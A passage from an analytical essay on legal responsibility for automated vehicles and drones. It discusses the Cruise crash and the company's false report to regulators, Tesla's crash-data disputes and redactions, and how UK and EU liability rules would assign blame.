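All these designs depend on someone showing investigators the record. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. The human driver fled.

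Cruise had detailed data on what its car did. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the data for the company and found that the software had detected the collision but classified it as a side impact, so the car moved to clear the lane instead of staying where it was. One of the cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not keep track of them. The car stopped again only because it mistakenly registered its uneven wheel speeds as a fault.

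A record of the car's movements alone would not have shown whether the software failed to recognise that a person was under the car, or recognised it and drove on anyway. Both would have been system faults, but they need different repairs. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision.

The dispute was over what Cruise told the authorities. Its staff met regulators the next day and played them a video. The California DMV later said it had seen only the first part, up to where the car stopped, and had learned about the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show the full video, but a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, though more than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise's first written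 reports to NHTSA also left it out.

The law firm found no proof that Cruise had intended to deceive regulators. That finding now looks too favorable to Cruise, because in November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty, and California's Public Utilities Commission had imposed one of $112,500.

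These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing permission to operate was much more serious. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company soon stopped running driverless cars anywhere in the country. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. A company deciding what to disclose would probably worry more about a suspension than a fine, but the threat of suspension also gives it a stronger motive to hide a bad crash.

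NHTSA's rules at the time required a report within a day of a serious crash and an update within ten days. NHTSA now asks for updates within a month of significant new information. The longer deadline gives companies time to study the data, but Cruise did not need more time to report facts it knew by the next morning.

### The crash data that Tesla could not find

The car in Key Largo also recorded its crash. Within minutes it uploaded a file of video and other data to Tesla's servers, then deleted its own copy. The plaintiffs asked for the file for years, but Tesla said it could not find the data. A police investigator had taken the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre in 2019, but a technician reported that the data on it were corrupted.

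The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs eventually hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had long studied Tesla's computers. The hacker used a copy of the computer's memory to recover the data and found evidence that the upload had reached Tesla. Tesla then found the file on its own servers. Its lawyer told the jury that the company had been clumsy but had not deliberately hidden anything.

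The file showed what the car had detected. Without it, the jury would have had McGee's admission that he was looking down and a log of his foot on the accelerator, but much less evidence about the software. A record that mainly covers the person's actions tends to make an accident look like operator fault.

Tesla's explanation is possible, since a large company can lose track of one file. But if the car had kept its copy, the plaintiffs would not have had to depend on Tesla's search. Regulation 157 requires the car to keep data that investigators can read from it, though the DSSAD stores far less than Tesla's file contained. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, but an order is of limited use if the company says it has none.

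### Redacted crash reports

A more recent crash shows how much the public can miss. On the morning of 22 August 2026, a Tesla ran off the left side of Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, crossed the grass median and hit a tree. The car then slid into oncoming traffic and struck an SUV, killing the SUV's driver, Phillip Eastman, 68. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, according to 6abc's *1 dead, 2 others injured following crash on Route 55* (2026).

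Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, matched the crash to a report that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. In the report, Tesla identified the car as a 2021 Model Y and listed its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Earlier news coverage had not mentioned driver assistance, and Lambert thinks the police probably did not know about it.

Companies have to report a fatal crash if driver assistance was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, and a car at 65 mph travels about 870 m in that time. The entry therefore does not show that the software steered across the median. The driver may have pulled the wheel and overridden the system, the system may have steered off the road while the driver failed to react, or it may have handed back control too late. Tesla redacted parts of the report, so the public version is consistent with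 all three.

Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, lists three fields that companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential in their crash reports: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. NHTSA notes that several companies, not only Tesla, have asked for this. The agency receives the full report, but police, victims' families and outside researchers usually see only the public version.

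The missing description is particularly important when a crash is hard to explain from the outside. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* describes a Model 3 that stood still in the middle lane of a Florida interstate in October 2025 until a truck hit it. State troopers could not explain why it had stopped. The driver may have stopped it, the software may have braked for something that wasn't there, or the driver may have passed out and the system stopped the car. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged but redacted all three fields. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company has withheld the reasons in two fatal crashes of this kind.

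In May 2026 another Model 3 crashed at 104 mph in Clute, Texas, killing its driver. Driver assistance was "verified engaged" in that crash too, according to Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash*. At that speed the driver was quite possibly pressing the accelerator, as McGee was, but the public cannot check this. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further cases with redacted records.

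Companies have some reasonable arguments for confidentiality. In a lawsuit that The Washington Post brought to obtain the withheld fields, Tesla argued that competitors could use them to judge how each version of its software performs. Descriptions of crashes can also reveal how a system works. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, supports more openness but warns that crash counts are misleading without context, such as a comparison with crashes in ordinary cars.

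The point about context is correct, but it supports publishing the descriptions more than withholding them. Competition is a stronger reason to withhold technical details, but the version number is still valuable to outsiders because a single update can introduce a defect, as one did with Waymo's school bus problem in August 2025. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical information deserves trade secret protection, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road are different.

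Tesla also weakens its case for secrecy by using its own data to advertise. Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to NHTSA in June that Tesla had promoted Full Self-Driving with misleading and incomplete safety statistics. If a company uses its crash data to persuade buyers, outsiders should be able to check the data.

The reports would be incomplete even without redactions. NHTSA says some companies used to confuse driver assistance with automated driving systems on the form, and the agency does not require companies to seek details they lack. The NTSB also found that Ford's system for sending data from its cars did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as whether an airbag had deployed. A company may therefore learn late, or never, that its automation was involved in a crash. The number of reports a company files depends partly on how well its cars send back data, so a company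 with better data can look more dangerous.

NHTSA could publish more and still protect trade secrets by replacing the free-text description with a few standard facts, such as who was steering, when the driver last touched the controls and which alerts the car gave. Competitors would learn very little from these facts. In Vineland, they would probably establish whether the driver or the car had steered across the median.

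## Laws that decide in advance who answers

A fuller crash report might show who steered the Tesla in Vineland, but Phillip Eastman's family could wait years for one, and it might still be inconclusive. Some laws reduce the need to wait by naming in advance the company that must answer for a machine, or by requiring the company to prove that its machine was not to blame.

Since 1909, long before automated cars, German law has made the keeper of a car pay for the harm it causes, even if the keeper was not careless. This is called strict liability. The victim does not have to prove fault, but still has to prove the harm, its cause and, in a product claim, usually a defect.

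The law professor David Vladeck gave four reasons for applying strict liability to driverless cars. He argued that people hurt through no fault of their own deserve compensation, and that the companies that create the cars can absorb the cost or spread it through their prices. Strict liability would also spare everyone the expense of arguing about fault where nobody can establish it, and a predictable rule may encourage innovation more than a "quixotic search" for fault. *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, 2021) quotes these reasons before defending a different approach.

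### A company behind every British car

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government may authorise a car to drive itself only if a suitable company or person takes general responsibility for ensuring that it drives safely and legally. This "authorised self-driving entity", probably the manufacturer or the software developer, must have a good reputation and enough money.

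Under the Act, a car counts as driving itself only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or the road in order to intervene immediately. Driver assistance doesn't qualify, and neither would Uber's test car in Tempe, so the Act's protections would not have helped McGee or Vasquez. A car might also not qualify if a remote worker watched its video feed, ready to press a stop button.

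If an authorised car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the car commits a "traffic infraction". The regulator ignores what a human driver might have been thinking and does not need to show that a programmer was careless. It can order the responsible company to prevent a repeat, compensate other road users or pay a penalty, and it can suspend the car's authorisation.

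A driverless taxi also needs a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator", which is a company rather than the person at the screen. It is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. One company could presumably be both this operator and the self-driving entity. If two companies share the roles, the self-driving entity escapes sanctions for an infraction only if the operating company's breach of its licensing requirements "wholly caused" it, so the self-driving entity can still be sanctioned if the software contributed at all.

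### The user's immunity at handover

Some authorised cars will need a user-in-charge, who sits within reach of the controls while the car drives itself. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that this person must stay awake but may watch a built-in screen. The user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself.

The immunity becomes complicated when the car prompts the user to take over. The UN's rules for automated lane keeping require the car to allow at least ten seconds for this.

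| What happens after the request | Is the user immune? |
|---|---|
| The car is still driving itself when it hits a cyclist at 8 seconds | Yes |
| The user takes over at 6 seconds, too late for any careful driver to avoid the crash the car has set up | Yes |
| The user takes over at 6 seconds and crashes through careless driving | No |
| The user never takes over, and there is a crash at 12 seconds although the car responds as its authorisation requires | No |
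| The user never takes over, and the car causes a crash at 12 seconds by failing to deal safely with this, as its authorisation requires | Yes |

Users who claim immunity must prove that they were in charge of an authorised car that was driving itself, and usually that the time to take over had not run out. This could be difficult without the company's data, and records in whole seconds might not show whether the time had run out if the crash happened close to the ten-second mark. But a user who argues that the car failed to deal safely with the missed handover needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

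The Act therefore protects users much better while the car is driving than after a failed handover. Elish's concern about autopilots could arise here too, because a car might give the required warning to someone who still could not take over properly. The Act requires that users have enough time to prepare and take control, but it does not set a number of seconds.

### Inspectors who do not assign blame

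The Act keeps learning from an accident separate from punishing anyone for it. Government inspectors will investigate what caused an incident, with powers to search premises, seize equipment and interview a witness before the police do. Their reports may include facts from which readers could infer blame, but may not give an opinion on who is to blame. This should avoid the confusion over probable cause that followed the Nogales and Tempe investigations.

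A separate regulator will decide on sanctions, and the Department for Transport plans a "firewall" to prevent it from obtaining the inspectors' evidence. People may speak more openly to the inspectors as a result, but the regulator may have to gather much of the same evidence again.

Most of this is not yet in operation. The UK government cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. It asked for views on a draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June. The principles were still a draft in September, when the transport industry group ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). A pilot programme began in May 2026, according to Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self driving vehicles*. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles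 for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

The 2018 act that makes insurers pay is already in force, as Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) notes. But it covers only vehicles that the government has officially recognised as automated, so it will have little effect until authorisations begin.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for death, injury and damage to private property, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. It covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording said "after 9 December", and the previous directive covered products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product first sold that day. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

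EU countries must write the rules into national law by the same date. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Older products stay under the old rules, so two identical robotaxis in one fleet may come under different laws for years.

The directive explicitly counts software as a product but exempts free and open-source software developed outside a business. Volunteers who work on ArduPilot would therefore owe nothing after a drone crash, but a company that sold a drone running their code could still be liable.

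Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update under the manufacturer's control. The rule is aimed at updates like Waymo's August 2025 release, which led its cars to pass school buses.

Courts must also consider the effects of a product's ability to keep learning. This deals with much of Matthias's worry about machines that change their own rules, at least for compensation. But a manufacturer can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Countries may remove this defence, but where they keep it, makers of learning machines will probably try to use it.

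### Who has to prove what

An injured person must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The directive makes this easier by requiring courts to presume:

- a defect, if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use
- a causal link, if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect
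- either or both, if technical complexity or something similar makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumption about disclosure would have helped the Key Largo plaintiffs in their long search for Tesla's crash data. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure. If a company then fails to produce evidence at its disposal, it has to prove that its product was not defective, which gives it a good reason to search its servers properly. The court can protect trade secrets while the claimant uses them, so secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding data, though the public may still never see the data.

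The presumption about difficult cases will help claimants more in some countries than in others. If the evidence makes a defect 70 percent likely, a claimant in Germany would probably lose without the presumption, because a German court ordinarily has to be fully convinced. A claimant in Ireland would not need it, because civil claimants there only have to show that something is more likely than not.

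The directive also prevents a manufacturer from paying less because a third party shared the blame. In a case like Key Largo, the manufacturer would owe the bystanders their full compensation instead of a third, and could then try to recover some of it from the driver. An injured person's own fault can still reduce what the manufacturer owes them, so the driver might receive less on their own claim.

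These rules help little if the product was sound and a company used it carelessly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to what an AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against companies that use these products carelessly therefore still depend on each country's law.

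### Remote drivers, robotaxis and delivery drones

Germany, California and the US aviation regulator have each dealt with a narrower problem.

| Rule | Who answers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The self-driving entity and the licensed operating company | Full implementation expected in the second half of 2027 |
| EU product liability directive | The manufacturer | Products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 |
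| German remote driving regulation | The remote driver, and the vehicle's keeper for compensation | Five-year trial from 1 December 2025 |
| California's notices for driverless violations | The manufacturer | From 1 July 2026 |
| US drone proposal, Part 108 | The company that runs the flights | Proposed in August 2025 |

Germany's regulation treats a remote driver as the driver of the vehicle. German road law ordinarily presumes that a driver was at fault for a crash unless the driver proves otherwise. The victim can also claim from the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that employs the remote driver, without proving that anyone was at fault. These rules help victims, but a remote driver whose video froze might need the company's connection records to answer a claim.

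In California, police used to have nobody to ticket when a car had no driver. Officers can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must report it to the DMV. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the DMV can use what it learns to restrict or suspend the company's permit. Like Tesla's crash report from Houston, the notice can identify who must answer for a mistake without showing whether the software or a remote worker made it.

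For small commercial drones, American rules currently make the remote pilot in command directly responsible for each flight. The Federal Aviation Administration's Part 108 proposal, which covers flights beyond the pilot's sight, would give most duties to the company operating the drone. The company would need a permit or certificate and would appoint an operations supervisor, and flight coordinators would monitor the aircraft. Neither would need the pilot's certificate that current rules require. A final rule could differ from the proposal.

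The change suits a case like Tolleson, where it was the company's job to stop launches after the first drone hit the crane. Holding the company responsible would be less suitable if it led investigators to overlook a coordinator who saw the crane and did nothing.

### A wrong answer under British and EU law

Suppose a driverless taxi approaches a school crossing where a patrol officer is holding up a stop sign. The car sends a remote assistant a query about whether the officer is signalling. The assistant wrongly answers "No", much as Waymo's agent did in Austin. The car drives on and breaks a child's leg.

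In Britain, once the new rules are in force, the insurer would pay if the car caused the accident while driving itself. The child's family would not need to prove that the assistant was careless or the software defective. The insurer could then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, perhaps the manufacturer or the assistant's employer.

The car has also committed a traffic infraction, and the self-driving entity would probably have to answer for it because the software acted on the "No". The entity could avoid a sanction only by persuading the regulator, or a tribunal on appeal, that a licensing breach by the operating company was the whole cause. One mistake by a well-trained assistant might not be a breach. If the operating company had put an untrained person on the shift, the regulator could penalise the company as well, but the car would still look like part of the cause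 because it needed only one wrong answer to drive through the crossing.

The Department for Transport says that remote assistance should not be safety critical and that the automated driving system should keep final responsibility for the driving. By that standard, the design would be hard to defend even if the assistant could see the sign perfectly.

In an EU country, the family could claim against the car's manufacturer under the directive but would have to show a defect. They would argue that people are entitled to expect a car not to drive through a school crossing because of one wrong answer. They could ask for the recorded question and answer and the software's estimate of what the sign showed. If the manufacturer failed to disclose these, the court would presume a defect.

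If the car was defective, the remote assistant's mistake would not reduce the compensation. The directive treats a digital service as part of the product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, and remote assistance may qualify. If it does not, the assistant is a third party whose mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

The classification matters if the court finds nothing wrong with the car itself. If the assistance counts as part of the product, the wrong answer might still make the product defective. Otherwise, the family would have to claim under national law against the company that employed the assistant or kept the car. In Germany they could claim from the keeper without proving fault, but in a country without such a rule they might have to show that the assistant or the employer was careless.

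The British rule is therefore better for the child, because it covers the accident whether the person or the software failed. But it still depends on whether the car was "driving itself", which might be unclear if the assistant had been steering. The Department for Transport notes that insurance may also need to cover remote human intervention.

### What a fixed answer leaves open

A law that names in advance who pays can improve design as well as compensate victims. Suppose a second check on each remote answer costs a company £2 million a year and prevents accidents costing £3 million. A company that always pays for those accidents saves £1 million by adding the check. If it pays only when a court finds it careless, it may leave the check out, because the court may never learn that the check was possible.

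This incentive is weaker when an insurer pays first, because the company then bears the cost only if the insurer recovers the money from it or raises its premium. To recover the money, the insurer may have to prove the defect, which the victim did not have to do. The insurer and the company then argue over whether the person or the machine was at fault, but both have lawyers and more time than the victim. This is still an improvement, since the victim no longer has to wait for the result.

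Insurers will need data for these claims. The British government is considering a rule that would make companies keep the relevant records for 39 months, three months longer than the usual three-year limit for injury claims. It is also considering whether to require companies to share the data with insurers. Without such a rule, an insurer could pay promptly and never find out whether the software had failed.

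A quick payment may also keep the public from learning the cause. Much of what the public knows about Autopilot's strikeouts came out because the plaintiffs in Benavides had to prove their case. If an insurer had paid at once and settled privately with Tesla, other drivers might never have heard of them. The British inspectors could make up for this if they publish thorough reports. The EU requires countries to publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts in these cases, but the requirement doesn't cover claims that settle.

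Neither law settles who deserves punishment. The British Act creates no specific offence of designing an unsafe car, though ordinary criminal law still applies. It is much tougher on dishonesty, making it a crime for a company to give the government false safety information or withhold information it has to provide. Managers who consent to this can go to prison for up to five years, or up to 14 if the offence conceals a heightened risk of a dangerous incident and someone then dies or is seriously injured in one. Cruise's false report would be an obvious candidate for such a rule. An honest company with a poor design would face regulatory sanctions instead, which seems right for a mistake but rather lenient for a company that knew of a serious danger and accepted it.

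### The case for keeping fault

Defenders of fault-based rules object that strict liability treats a careful company much like a careless one. They can also point out that product liability is less strict than it sounds. To decide whether a design was defective, a court usually has to consider what the product should have done, which is close to asking whether the designers did their job.

Smart and colleagues argue that courts can find fault even when a machine behaves unpredictably. Developers can't control everything a machine will do, but they can control how thoroughly they test it and how clearly they explain its limits. Smart and colleagues identify four failures:

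- **Syntactic:** developers do not explain how the sensors might fail to recognise things, such as a truck that looks like a cloud.
- **Semantic:** the software does not correctly express what people wanted it to do.
- **Testing:** nobody tests a situation that the machine should be able to handle.
- **Warning:** users do not learn about a limit that could hurt someone.

One example of a harmful surprise is a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that sucked up the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor in 2015. The robot presumably did not recognise her hair as an obstacle, and its designers may not have thought about people who sleep on floor mats. A court could ask whether the company had tested the robot around sleeping people or warned its customers. Those questions are much easier to answer than whether anyone could have predicted the robot's exact path.

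At the school crossing, the same approach might uncover an ambiguous question, a lack of tests with wrong answers, or a failure to tell assistants that the car would act on a single "No". An engineer could fix any of these problems, but an insurer's payment does not identify them. The approach also allows several parties to be at fault, including a user who ignored a clear warning.

Its weakness is that an injured child's family has little chance of finding out what a company tested or what its engineers told one another. Disclosure helps, but someone still has to pay experts to interpret the records. Smart and colleagues accept that strict liability may be the better rule in some contexts, and offer their approach as an additional way to justify liability. It is probably most useful after the victim has been compensated, when an insurer and two companies are arguing over who should bear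 the cost. They can afford the experts, and they need a basis for dividing the cost.
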